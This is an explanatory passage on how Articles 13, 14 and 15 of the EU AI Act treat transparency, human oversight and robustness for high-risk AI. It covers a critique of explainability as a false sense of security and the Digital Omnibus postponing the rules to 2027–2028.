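| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The organisations that use the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately |
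| 14, human oversight | People can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs appropriately and resists attempts to exploit its weaknesses |

Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples or poisoned training data. An explanation can't replace these measures. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Showing them a reason for each output isn't enough to meet this requirement, and experiments have found that explanations can increase overreliance.

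In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) criticise the Act as vague about explanations. They quote Article 13 from the 2021 proposal and argue that it sets no measurable threshold for transparency and leaves other bodies to define the technical requirements. They expect companies to spend heavily on explainable models to reduce their legal risk, even if those models are no more accurate or safe, and fear that compliance will become a "box-ticking" exercise.

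Under Article 13 alone, a bank could give a clear reason for every loan decision and still use a model that applicants can easily fool. The robustness requirement in Article 15 partly addresses this, because the bank's supplier couldn't meet it with explanations alone. Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate" robustness, so much will depend on how precisely standards and regulators define it.

None of these requirements applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Road vehicles largely fall under separate EU legislation, so even then Article 15 wouldn't directly require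 a car to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it.
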